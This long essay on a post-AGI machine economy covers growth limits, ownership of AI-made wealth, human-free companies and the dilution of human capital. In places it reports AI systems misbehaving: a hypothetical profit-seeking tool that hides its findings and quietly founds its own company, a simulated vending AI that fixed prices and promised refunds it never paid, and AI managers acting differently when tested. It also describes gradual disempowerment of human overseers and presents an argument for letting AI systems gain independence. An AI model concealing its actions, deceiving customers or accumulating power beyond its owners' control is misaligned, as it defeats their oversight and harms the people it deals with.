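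Suppose 5 per cent of tasks can never be automated. Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that unlimited output from the other tasks would multiply total output by about 3.6. Binder replies that people freed from those tasks could do the remaining 5 per cent, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. Binder is right to count these extra workers, which the formula leaves out, but they would need the right skills. A former shop assistant cannot quickly learn to run a lithography machine, and Lee's doubts about replacing the chip industry's know-how apply here too.

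Many of the weak links are also in services that a machine economy could do without. Jones and Tonetti mention running a kindergarten, playing professional sport and looking after a confused patient at night, none of which is needed to make steel. Their example of rewiring a renovated building is closer to the work that might slow a machine economy's growth. Trammell and Korinek show that the stock of machines can grow rapidly even while the supply of consumer goods still depends on human labour.

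The main disagreement is therefore about when full automation will arrive. Binder starts from the day AI can do all human work, while Jones and Tonetti ask how long the economy will take to get there. Growth explodes in their model too once machines can do every task. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation sooner, so it predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest case. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) takes the opposite view.

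Some economists in the survey also expected slow adoption, because electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. A sceptic in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection* adds that American growth stayed near 2 per cent through electrification and the arrival of computers. Binder answers that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it, and that people have taken up generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet. A member of Epoch AI also calls the spread of AI "extraordinarily fast" in the group's *AI in 2040*. This speed is good evidence about software, but robots must be built in factories, and few humanoid robots were doing industrial work in 2026.

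### Metals, energy and chips

Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit on natural resources is unlikely to stop growth in the foreseeable future, since resources account for less than 5 per cent of the economy's income, but resources could still slow it. In one of their models, the quantity of land is fixed and land earns 5 per cent of income, so long-run growth is 20 times the rate of technological progress. Progress of 1 per cent a year would then give growth of 20 per cent, which is very fast by historical standards but far below yearly doubling.

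Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, and Binder finds that poorer ores would barely slow the early doublings. Copper is among the harder cases: in an economy ten times today's size, miners would work ore with about 0.15 per cent copper, and each ton of copper would take roughly 3.3 times as much capital. Below about 0.1 per cent, the energy needed may jump a hundredfold or more, though aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. With solar, batteries and nuclear power instead, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

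An economy could not keep doubling every year for long on Earth. People use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight brings to the surface. If energy use grew in step with output, it would match that supply after about twelve doublings.

Chips may be a more immediate limit. In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader suggested that factories might struggle to double the output of advanced chips every year. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital required and that more spending could make up for long lead times. He also said that he had not studied the matter in detail, and that the problem might not be visible in the tables because they group chips into a larger industry. But an input can limit growth even if it is a small share of cost. In the robot-and-tool economy, growth would be limited to 100 robots a year even if the imported chip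 cost one dollar.

### Would anyone want so much?

Another reader asked who would be "buying a car every other day", arguing that if people stay in control, the economy can grow only as fast as they want more things. Binder's essay partly answers this. Bringing everyone in the world up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so there could be demand for at least the first three doublings. After that, growth would need some other purpose. Readers suggested arms races and attempts to remake the world to fit an ideology or religion, but the questioner thought these were very different from ordinary economic growth.

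Rivalry could give countries a reason to keep reinvesting what their machines produce. Binder compares two countries of equal size, one of which reinvests everything while the other reinvests half. After two years the first produces about twice as much as the second. He similarly expects regulation to slow the machines but not stop them, because if one country bans them, another can build them and become far richer, so "someone would say yes". This is a strong reason to doubt that a ban in one country would hold back the world, but a weaker basis for predicting speed. Governments that feared the same outcome might agree on limits, and even a permissive government might require inspections and permits. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little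 indication of how likely it is.

### What a two-year lead is worth

At today's growth rates, a country two years ahead of an equal rival produces perhaps 5 per cent more. The leading country would produce twice as much as its rival if output doubled every two years, and four times as much if output doubled every year. It would keep that advantage for as long as both grew at the same rate. Binder expects the gap to matter most in war, because an automated economy could produce more weapons than its rivals, from artillery shells to drones, and would need few people to make or use them.

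The lead would be worth less at the start, when a country's electricity supply would take more than two years to double. But machinery and metals, the industries that arms production draws on, would grow fastest in those years. A rival might therefore see little change in the leader's total output until the leader could already make far more weapons. The leader would still be vulnerable if it bought its chips abroad.

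## Who would decide what the machines produce?

An economy of self-building machines can double every year only if someone keeps putting nearly all of its output into building more machines. Under present law, that choice belongs to the machines' owner. Robots and the software that runs them are property, and whatever a robot makes, including other robots, belongs to its owner. A person who owned one automated factory and let the number double ten times would own 1,024 factories without buying another.

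Effective control is the practical ability to decide what an asset does, and someone other than the owner may have it. In Burnham's example, stockholders owned a car company but decided almost nothing about its cars. The law is fairly clear about who would own the output of a machine economy, but it provides much less guidance on who would control it.

### Who owns what an AI makes

*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) applies ordinary property rules to a hard case. A company called Parent builds an AI tool that looks for gaps between existing patents and drafts new inventions to fill them. Parent tells the tool to make a profit. The tool finds several valuable gaps, doesn't report them, sets up a company called Orphan, Inc., and sells medical software based on them. Nobody at Parent asked for this or knows about it.

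The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns an AI agent that another agent creates without instructions. Fagan disagrees, citing the doctrine of accession, which gives a new thing to the owner of whatever it is most closely connected with. A calf belongs to the owner of the cow, and interest belongs to the owner of the money. These examples don't fit AI exactly, since a program, unlike a calf, can run for years far from its maker. Fagan finds a closer match in the rule that goods made from two people's materials belong to whoever supplied the more valuable part. The tool did the searching and selling, but it could do neither until Parent had built it.

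That rule could also be argued in Orphan's favour. Fagan quotes David Hume's remark that one part of a compound object may count for more because its existence is "more separate and independent". His stronger argument is that companies would spend less on developing such tools if they might lose the results, so he would give Parent all of Orphan's output, not just a share.

Sometimes no one can trace a program to its maker, because the maker lost it or hid the connection to escape tax and liability. If the program sits on a firm's private server, Fagan would give it to that firm. If it runs on rented cloud computers, he would give it to the first person to gain decrypted access, much as a hunter comes to own a deer by catching it. Governments could offer bounties for programs that nobody would otherwise find worth capturing. Fagan sees no advantage in making the state the default owner, because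 the state would not control the program until someone captured it.

Robots and steelworks should be easier to trace than software because they stand on somebody's land, draw power from somebody's grid and cannot move to another country overnight. For most of a machine economy, accession would therefore probably give ownership to the people or companies that owned the first machines.

### Companies with no people in them

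Orphan, Inc. also needs a legal system that allows companies with no people behind them. Fagan thinks American law probably doesn't allow them. Delaware, for instance, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person. The limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) proposed using one to house autonomous software. A person would found the LLC, sign an agreement binding it to follow a program's decisions, and then leave.

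The model American statute dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members, but Fagan notes that founders may be able to opt out of this rule. New York allows 180 days or any other period set in the operating agreement. Bayern has also described a way to avoid dissolution by using two LLCs. The founder makes each a member of the other and then withdraws from both, leaving each company as the other's only member and neither with a human member.

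One permissive government may be enough to make such companies common. Courts generally apply the law of a company's home jurisdiction to its internal affairs, so Bayern (2019) expects an autonomous company formed in one place to be able to operate in others. *Algorithmic Entities* (2021) argues that companies without human controllers would greatly worsen the threat from AI.

Argentina's government has proposed something close to this. In 2026 it sent the Senate a bill to recognise "automated companies", which elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria* describes as firms with no employees that do their ordinary business through algorithms or AI agents. Each would pay for any damage out of its own assets. President Javier Milei defended the plan in the Financial Times by comparing it to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602, according to Ámbito's *Javier Milei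 impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores*. The same article reports experts' warnings of "artificial impunity". The original text let AI agents sit on company boards. In August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, said the bloc would seek to require responsible humans. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* describes the bill as still under debate.

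Several American states have moved in the opposite direction, starting with Idaho in 2022. Idaho's law, reprinted in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects, but does not affect existing corporations. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, land, weather or plants. An animal-rights group has challenged the Utah law in court, and the case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

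AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts 12 states where legislators have introduced such bills and four where they have become law, including North Dakota and Tennessee. The count of laws is a little high. North Dakota's legislators removed the ban before they passed the bill, which now only defines the word "person", as Liebman explains in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026). Tennessee's law of April 2026 also defines "person", but it explicitly excludes AI, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine", according to FastDemocracy's summary.

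Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further by barring AI systems from owning or controlling property and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), any assets associated with an AI would go to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". That could mean three different companies. The bill had three committee hearings in autumn 2025, the last on 13 November, and was still in committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*. Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 for a bill to deny AI personhood, but it stalled in the Senate (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). A Kentucky legislator announced a similar bill in September (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*,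 2026).

These laws change little for now, because AI systems have no legal rights in any state. They mainly stop judges from creating such rights. AI Frontiers also points out that the enacted laws do not address whether AI can run a corporation, which is a legal person. A machine economy could therefore develop in Idaho or Utah in which corporations own every machine, human shareholders own every corporation, and AI makes every decision. Proposals to let AI systems own property themselves bear on a different question, whether machines would respect human property.

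### Owners who cannot follow their managers

Anyone who delegates work faces what economists call the principal-agent problem. The agent, who does the work, may want something different from the principal, who delegates it, and usually knows more about how the work is going. If profits fall, a shareholder can't easily tell whether the chief executive is wasting money or the company has had bad luck.

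Berle and Means showed in the 1930s why this gets worse when a company has many small shareholders. If the managers of a $10 billion company waste $50 million a year, a shareholder with a 0.01 per cent stake, worth $1 million, loses $5,000 a year. A $200,000 investigation would be worth paying for as a group, but no shareholder of that size has any reason to pay for it alone, so they all wait for someone else to. Bayern makes a related point when he asks whether a company with no members is really different from one with thousands of members who can act only if they all agree.

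AI managers would also be hard to supervise because they could make so many decisions so quickly. Suppose an AI system makes a million purchasing decisions a day for an industrial group. A person who spends five minutes on each could check 96 in a working day, so checking them all would take more than 10,000 people. About ten people could check one decision in every thousand. They would soon notice a common fault, but they would catch a fault that occurred ten times a day only about once every hundred days, and they would almost certainly miss a single disastrous order.

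*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) describes "misalignment" as AI researchers' name for the principal-agent problem. The two overlap, but a human manager who cheats usually wants something, such as money or an easy life. An AI manager may do harm without wanting anything for itself, by pursuing its target too literally. Fagan's tool generated profit, as it was told to. Parent had a legal right to the proceeds throughout but could not use that right until somebody found out.

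The blog's remedy is a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. The government would issue each one a secure digital key, and the AI agent that held the key would control the company's assets. Plaintiffs would know whom to sue, and courts could seize the assets of a company that broke the law. This would help people the company had injured, but it would not help shareholders understand why the company had chosen, for example, to build another steelworks.

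The legal duty to supervise may also shrink. Fagan expects that once software clearly outperforms human specialists, directors could meet their duty by doing little more than checking that it is up to date. He compares them to accountants, whom nobody expects to redo a calculator's sums by hand. The comparison works for tax returns, his main example, but poorly for the most important decision in a machine economy, which is how much to pay out to people and how much to spend on more machines. Unlike a sum, that decision has no single right answer, because it depends on what the owners want.

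### How control could pass without anyone taking it

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through many small handovers to AI, without any seizure of power. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which starts from the premise that today's economy serves people fairly well because it depends on their spending and labour. Shops sell coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because someone needs their work. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the United States, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to pay for labour.

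Companies hand over the first decisions to AI because it saves money. Two manufacturers might both use AI to compare steel suppliers, but only one has a manager approve each order. The manager is worth the cost while the AI makes frequent mistakes. As the AI improves, the manager catches fewer errors but takes just as long. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to fall behind, perhaps until they can no longer compete.

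Human judgement then becomes the slowest step. If analysing an order takes ten hours and a manager takes one hour to approve it, approval accounts for 9 per cent of the total time. If AI cuts the analysis to a minute, that share rises to 98 per cent, and the firm can save little more time except by shortening or removing the manager's approval.

The handover also becomes harder to reverse. Firms stop training buyers when they expect to automate buying, and young people stop learning the trade. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment", and it can begin before the AI is good enough to do the job. A firm that later wanted a person to take charge again might find nobody who understood the business.

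Finally, households' share of spending falls. As wages fall, households have less to spend unless they receive income from capital or the government. Meanwhile, AI systems choose more of the investments and suppliers, so a growing share of orders is for chips, power stations and robots. Suppose households buy 70 of every 100 units of output and firms buy the other 30. If household purchases double in ten years while firms' purchases double every two years, households end up buying 140 units out of 1,100, or 13 per cent. They buy twice as much as before but matter much less to anyone deciding what to produce. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute when machines outbid people for land, energy and materials, and people can no longer afford necessities.

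The last step is the weakest. Replacing workers with machines moves income from workers to the machines' owners, but not necessarily to the machines themselves. If the owners spend their dividends on houses and holidays, firms will build houses and resorts. Spending will go mainly to what machines need only if the owners keep choosing to reinvest, rivals force them to, or they have lost the power to stop. Kulveit and colleagues argue for the last two. Whether competition is strong enough to force owners to reinvest depends on selection among firms. The earlier steps, from cheap delegation to lost skills, need no such assumption and seem likely wherever AI performs well.

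In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger had already described a possible end to such a process, in which AI displaces people from most economic activity and machines keep an economy going by producing for and trading with one another. Destroying the human economy as a side effect would do little harm to the machine one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is closer to Kulveit and colleagues' account. It uses "erosion of control" to mean a slow transfer of decisions to AI systems that people come to find indispensable.

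The two dangers could arrive decades apart. A machine economy that can do without people needs almost complete closure, and no group of machines has come close to that. Erosion of control requires only that switching the AI off would do more harm than people are willing to accept. A power grid run by AI could reach that point while thousands of human technicians still repaired it.

### How much have people handed over?

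The most direct trials have been in small shops. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people carried the goods and filled the shelves. The shop lost money, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). The model failed to take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid.

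With newer models, better tools and a second AI as chief executive, the shop later made a profit in most weeks. The AI chief executive approved requests for lenient terms about eight times as often as it refused them. When the Wall Street Journal tried a version in its newsroom late in 2025, reporters gained effective control of the shop and persuaded the AI to give away its stock, including a games console, partly by showing it forged company documents.

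Later models were better at business, but at least one behaved unethically. In a simulation that Andon Labs reported in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 started with $500 and had about $8,000 after a simulated year of running a vending machine. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It fixed prices with competing machines and promised refunds that it never paid, which an owner who looked only at the balance would not have noticed.

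Running a vending machine is much simpler than running a steel industry, and AI has improved a good deal since these trials. Software development is a better guide to what happens when people delegate more. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. This is evidence against the idea that competition has already pushed people out of the decisions, since Google DeepMind is one of the companies best placed to remove them. The figure doesn't measure how much those people understood of the code they were steering, which would be a better indicator of control.

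### Can owners keep AI managers in line?

Owners have ways to control an AI manager that shareholders lack with a human one. They can record every message it sends and every order it places. Before giving it a budget, they can test copies of it in thousands of simulated situations, including some designed to tempt it into misconduct. They can change the instructions of every copy at once. They can also replace it overnight without paying severance, facing a lawsuit or losing deputies who resign out of loyalty.

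AI could also solve much of the problem that Berle and Means identified. The shareholder who loses $5,000 a year won't pay $200,000 for an investigation, but would pay $200 for an AI to read the company's records. The same AI could find other dissatisfied shareholders and help them organise a vote. On this view, AI would make human owners more powerful than they have been since Burnham's day, because they would no longer depend on a class of human managers.

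This reply is convincing for a single owner who pays attention, but less so for a teacher whose pension fund holds shares in another fund, which holds shares in a thousand companies. The auditing AI may also share the manager's blind spots, particularly if both are copies of the same model. A model that can tell a test from real work may behave better in the test. An owner who replaces a bad AI manager will usually appoint another AI, so the owner keeps the power to hire and dismiss but may understand the business no better than before.

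An owner who can dismiss the manager still has a great deal of power. In the economy where people receive 20 units of output and machines receive 80, the owner can replace the manager and tell the next one to give people 50. The owner then governs, even if they know nothing about steel, as long as the firm can survive the change and the old manager will leave.

### Slave soldiers who took over Egypt

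In 1250, the sultan of Egypt learned that such a manager might not leave. His father, al-Salih Ayyub, had bought many boys, mostly Kipchak Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and trained them as cavalry. These soldiers were called mamluks, from the Arabic for "owned". Al-Salih trusted them more than free soldiers because they had no families or allies in Egypt and owed their positions to him. An owner might prefer an AI manager to a human one for much the same reason.

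Al-Salih died in November 1249, while a French crusading army was invading Egypt. The mamluks helped defeat it. Al-Salih's heir, Turanshah, then began to promote his own followers over the mamluks, and in May 1250 they killed him. They put al-Salih's widow, Shajar al-Durr, on the throne and soon replaced her with one of their own commanders. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

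Most mamluks were freed at the end of their training, so the men who took power were generally former slaves. But the biographer al-Subki tells of a judge in Cairo under al-Salih who found that several serving commanders still belonged to the state treasury. The judge declared their contracts invalid and had the men auctioned so that they could be freed properly. If the story is accurate, these commanders were giving orders to free Egyptians while they were legally government property. They could do so because their power came from their horses, weapons and training.

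The comparison fails in several ways. The mamluks wanted land, pay and high office, and they killed Turanshah when he threatened their share. They had also grown up together in barracks, which gave them the unity that Mosca thought a ruling minority needs. Nobody has shown that AI managers in rival firms have a common interest, although copies of one model might act alike without one. Owners might be able to read an AI system's thoughts, test copies of it and retrain it, none of which al-Salih could do with his soldiers. The mamluks were also an army, whereas an AI system that buys steel has no weapons, so the parallel becomes close only if owners also leave their defence to machines.

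In another respect, the mamluks were weaker than self-replicating machines would be. They needed Egyptian peasants to feed them. They also largely excluded their own sons from their ranks, so they had to keep buying boys from abroad, and anyone who closed the slave routes could have cut off the regime's supply of soldiers. Machines that could build their own replacements would not need peasants or slave dealers.

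## Would human owners keep their share of the wealth?

Owners who understand little of what their AI managers do could still live very well as long as they kept receiving dividends, but it is less certain that they would keep owning most of the economy. A group's share of total wealth can be diluted even while its wealth grows. A family that goes from owning all of a $1 million business to owning a tenth of a $100 million one is ten times richer, but its share has fallen by 90 per cent.

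To separate dilution from other dangers, assume that there is no war and that courts enforce every property claim. A later section covers whether machines would have reason to respect those claims. Assume too that people own nearly everything at the start, and that some machines can build up their own wealth, either because the law allows it or through companies that no person controls.

### The case for living as rentiers

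Human owners would begin with a large gain. Owners of capital in rich countries have historically received 20 to 40 per cent of national income. In the December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell expects that share to approach 100 per cent once machines can do all the work, because extra robots would stay useful without extra workers.

A household with $100,000 of machines in an economy that doubles every year would earn $100,000 in the first year. If it spends a tenth of that and reinvests the rest, it starts the second year with $190,000. After ten years of this, it can spend about $6 million a year without having worked or shown any talent for business. If all the machines belonged to households like this one, people would own the whole economy indefinitely.

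### How new wealth could escape its old owners

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks human owners could keep their share of the wealth, but does not expect this by default. Millidge thinks it may be the best outcome from a purely human point of view. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* compares human owners to the landed aristocrats of 1750, who held most of the capital and ran the government but still lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years.

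Part of the trouble was that capital changed form, from mostly farmland before the Industrial Revolution to increasingly factories, mines and railways afterwards. Wealthy people today may likewise own the wrong kinds of capital. The poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, and Trammell points out that a cheap house doesn't help make robots, chips or energy. For the price of the median American house, a family could buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which could be used for solar panels.

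People who invest through an index fund could still lose part of their share of the wealth, because the fund holds companies that already exist. Suppose an economy worth 100, all of it in existing firms, doubles to 200, with half the growth in those firms and half in new ones that needed hardly any outside money. Investors who held every old firm now own 150 of the 200, or 75 per cent. Millidge notes that many early industrialists started with a small loan for one mill or mine and paid for the rest out of profits, so there was little for outsiders to buy. Buying in may be getting harder, since most people cannot invest in private firms and, by Trammell's figures, those firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Trammell adds that AI could reverse the trend by making private firms easier to value and small savings easier to pool.

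Owners also capture less of the wealth their property produces when they do not know what it is worth to others. Suppose people own two identical factories and rent them to two independent AI agents, one of which could pay 100 and the other 60. If the owners must set one price, they do best to charge 60, and the first agent keeps 40. To take everything, they would need to know the most each agent could pay. Millidge argues that feudal landlords came close to taking everything because a field's yield was predictable and tenants had nowhere else to go. In a fast-changing economy, the agent would know much more about its prospects than the landlord would. It could save its 40, buy a factory and stop paying rent.

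### What a small leak does

Let *x* be the fraction of human wealth that passes to machines each time the economy doubles. If none of it comes back, the human share after *n* doublings is (1 − *x*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The table shows this share over twelve doublings, about as many as the sunlight reaching Earth could power.

| Leak per doubling | Doublings until the human share halves | Human share after 12 doublings | Human wealth after 12 doublings |
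|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 89% | about 3,600 times the start |
| 10% | 6.6 | 28% | about 1,160 times the start |
| 33% | 1.7 | 0.8% | about 34 times the start |

Millidge calls it essentially impossible for the original owners to keep control of a growing economy unless they capture 100 per cent of the new value. This is true if growth continues long enough. But if owners failed to capture only 1 per cent of the new value, people would still own most of the economy when it ran short of sunlight, and their wealth would have nearly doubled each time the economy did.

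The result also depends heavily on the assumption that wealth never passes from machines back to people. Machines make bad investments too, and governments can tax them. If 1 per cent of human wealth passed to machines in each round and 1 per cent of machine wealth passed to people, the human share would settle at half instead of falling to zero.

The third row of the table comes from stock-market history. Bernstein and Arnott (2003), in *Earnings Growth*, found that American earnings and dividends per share grew about 2 per cent a year more slowly than the economy during the twentieth century. The difference went to new companies and newly issued shares. For every share that existed in 1926, there were about five and a half by late 2001. Since the American economy doubled about every 20 years, a lag of 2 per cent a year cuts a shareholder's stake by a third with each doubling.

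It is unclear how that figure would apply to an economy that doubles every year. The human share would take 34 years to halve if dilution stayed at 2 per cent per calendar year, but less than two years if it stayed at a third per doubling. Millidge expects a rate nearer the faster one, because rapid growth creates new firms and fortunes sooner. Bernstein and Arnott also thought that rapid technical change would increase dilution, since obsolescence destroys the value of a factory "as surely as bombs and bullets".

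But the shareholders in this calculation spent their dividends. In the same data, American shares returned 6.7 per cent a year after inflation from 1900 to 2000, including dividends, while the economy grew by 3.3 per cent. Returns exceeded growth in 14 of the 16 countries that Bernstein and Arnott compared; in Japan the two were equal, and in Italy returns were slightly lower. Before taxes and fees, an American who reinvested every dividend would have owned a rising share of the economy despite the new firms.

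A machine economy might remove that protection. Returns can stay above growth when owners as a group spend a good part of their income. When the economy of robots and tools reinvested all its output, its stock grew as fast as the return on it. Human owners could not offset a leak by saving more than everyone else, because the machines would already be saving everything.

### Machines that never spend

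People could fall behind even if nothing leaked. Suppose the economy doubles every year, people spend 10 per cent of their capital income, and the machines that own wealth spend nothing. With continuous reinvestment, human wealth doubles nine times while machine wealth doubles ten times. The ratio of human to machine wealth therefore halves every ten years, and people who started with 99 per cent of all wealth would be down to half after about 66 years. If owners reinvest only once a year, as the household above did, the ratio takes thirteen and a half years to halve.

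In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey suggested a stark version of this result, in which the families who care most about the future end up with all the capital. The economist Robert Becker proved it in 1980 for an economy in which the return on capital falls as capital accumulates. The most patient families keep saving until the return only just rewards them for waiting. Everyone else finds that return too low to be worth the wait, so they spend their savings and end up with only their wages. The proof assumes that families last for ever, never become more or less patient, foresee the future correctly, cannot borrow against later wages and pay no taxes on capital.

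In a machine economy there are no wages to fall back on, so a family that spent all its capital would be destitute. But the return on capital need not fall as machines multiply, so impatient families need not run down their capital. Their wealth could grow for ever while their share of the total shrank towards zero. In the simplest standard model, each family spends a fixed fraction of its wealth every year. If people spent 3 per cent and machines nothing, the ratio of human to machine wealth would halve about every 23 years, whether the economy doubled in one year or in ten.

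When investments are risky, long-run wealth depends on how much an investor stakes as well as on patience. Suppose a bet on a coin toss pays back three times the stake or nothing. Someone who stakes all their money each time has the highest average winnings but will almost certainly lose everything. Someone who stakes half doubles their money on a win and halves it on a loss, so it doesn't grow in the long run. The Kelly rule is to stake the share that gives the fastest long-run growth, which here is a quarter and yields about 6 per cent a round. Trammell concludes that over a long enough period nearly all wealth would go to those who start rich, save almost all their income, invest in roughly this way and can bind themselves and their heirs to continue.

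Nothing on that list requires the saver to be a machine. A billionaire could set up a trust, run by AI, that reinvested everything for centuries. Trammell expects more such arrangements, and notes that the American rule requiring charitable foundations to spend 5 per cent of their assets each year would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher. But such a trust would keep up with the machines only by reinvesting everything, as they do. It would nominally preserve the human share of the wealth, but people would get nothing from it until someone was allowed to spend.

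People might also save a larger share of their income as they grew richer, as the rich do today compared with the poor. To keep spending a tenth of its income, the household would have to spend $6 million a year by its eleventh year, and hundreds of times more a decade later. If its wants grew more slowly than its income, it would spend a shrinking fraction, and its share of the wealth would fall more slowly. The ten-year halving is therefore best read as the result if spending grows as fast as income.

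### What happened to the landed aristocracy

British landowners declined about as much as Millidge suggests. Doepke and Zilibotti (2008), in *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism*, report that landowners made up 95 per cent of the 189 people who died between 1809 and 1858 leaving more than £1 million, but only 7 per cent of the 273 who did so between 1900 and 1939.

Landowners grew richer for much of this period. Rents per acre tripled between 1790 and 1878, partly because industry and a growing population needed more from the land. In 1810 the average gentleman's estate was more than three times as large as that of the average merchant or industrialist, but by 1875 it was 16 per cent smaller. This was dilution in the strict sense, but later the landowners also became poorer. Rents dropped by 27 per cent between 1878 and 1910, and indebted families sold land on a huge scale. The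 percentages imply that the number of landed millionaires fell from about 180 in the first period to about 19 in the second.

The landowners' habits explain much of the fall. They bought few government bonds and hardly any shares in the East India Company, though both were available long before there were factories. Many borrowed against their land to pay for houses, marriages and the London season, and one observer in 1847 thought that between half and two-thirds of English land was mortgaged. Early industrialists lived modestly and put their profits back into the business. Doepke and Zilibotti attribute the difference to upbringing, because craftsmen's families had much more reason to teach their children patience than families with secure rents did. They reject the idea that landowners merely lacked the right skills, because many of the new industrialists had no background in manufacturing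 either.

This looks more like the patient-saver result than a leak, because the landowners had the money to buy into the new economy and chose to spend it instead. That is mildly encouraging for human owners, who could choose to invest, though they would be competing with machines that might not spend at all.

*The Wealth of the Richest* (Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues, 2017) uses Sweden's unusually full records of what people owned when they died to estimate the nobility's share of private wealth. That share fell from 29 per cent in 1750 to 10 per cent in 1850 and 5 per cent in 1900, halving roughly every 60 years. The nobles' share in Paris fell at a similar pace, from 30 per cent in 1847 to 15 per cent in 1911. The average Swedish noble was still 19 times as rich as the average Swede in 1900, down from 60 times in 1750.

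In Sweden, the nobles who moved their wealth out of land fell behind those who concentrated it there. The lesser nobles, much as an adviser would have recommended, shifted into claims and investments such as loans and shares, which rose from 23 to 53 per cent of their wealth while land fell from 50 to 30. The counts and barons increased the proportion they held in rural property from 37 to 69 per cent. Land prices quadrupled between 1850 and 1900, and the greatest landowners were still among the richest people in the country at the end of the century. As late as 2004, by Bengtsson and colleagues' count, 31 of Sweden's 50 largest holders of arable land belonged to the old nobility.

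Holding land may not have caused the difference in these figures, since the counts and barons were richer to begin with. Still, the figures weaken the claim that owners of old capital must lose to owners of new capital. Sweden's growing population needed land and could not manufacture it, and the same would be true of a machine economy. Natural resources earn only a small share of income now, but Trammell thinks their share would presumably approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories filled the world.

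### Can a machine get rich if it owns nothing?

The law let the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats keep what they made, while their steam engines owned nothing. If the law bars machines from owning property, and that ban holds, machines cannot dilute human owners' share of the wealth. New fortunes would still displace old ones, but people would own them all.

Trammell goes further and expects new fortunes to become rare. Founders and early employees now capture much of the value of a fast-growing firm, which stops the largest investors of one generation from owning everything in the next. An AI founder would be capital, so its gains would go to its owner, who would already be rich. The essayist L Rudolf L also expects existing capital to matter more after full automation. Talent is surprisingly hard to buy today. Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had far more money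 for most of its history, but still fell well behind. Anyone who could pay for the computers could run copies of an AI as good as SpaceX's best engineers. A later section considers the fixed human elite that might result.

Most of the disagreement between these forecasts and Millidge's is over who employs the talent. If landowners had held 99 per cent of the capital during the Industrial Revolution, and 99 per cent of the inventors and mill managers had worked loyally to enrich them, the landowners would have had little trouble finding the new investments or setting the right rents. AI that served its human owners faithfully could help them in the same way, provided it was as capable as the AI working for itself. Independent AI agents, by contrast, would be like the penniless founders of the past, who were talented and free to keep what they earned.

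A ban on machine ownership therefore protects people only if owners also keep effective control. An AI manager that retained profits year after year, against its shareholders' wishes, would in practice be accumulating wealth, even though it legally owned nothing. Machines might also accumulate wealth through companies with no human members, which Argentina's bill might make easier to create. Millidge sees little commercial reason to build AI agents that work for themselves, but thinks they could arise by mistake, through the actions of hostile people, or as firms gradually allowed their systems more freedom. In a comment on Trammell's essay, Kulveit sided with Millidge and expected the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero. That prediction is too confident, because people would start out writing the property laws and owning nearly everything, and how much wealth they lost to machines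 would depend largely on what they allowed.

### Would a smaller share be so bad?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett doubts that people should try to prevent a peaceful decline, in which they would lose relative wealth and influence but keep their rights. They could still become much richer, as many individual aristocrats did while their class faded. Barnett distinguishes this from a violent decline, in which machines kill people or take what they have. Barnett also draws a moral comparison with parents, who don't object when their children grow up, become independent and gain power. If some AI systems come to have minds as rich as a person's, Barnett sees no good reason to refuse them the same freedom merely because they are not biological.

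That moral argument depends on whether such systems would have experiences or preferences that matter, which nobody yet knows how to determine. The economic argument is easier to check, and it holds for anything machines can make in quantity. In the worst row of the table, people end up with less than 1 per cent of the wealth but can buy about 34 times as many manufactured goods as before.

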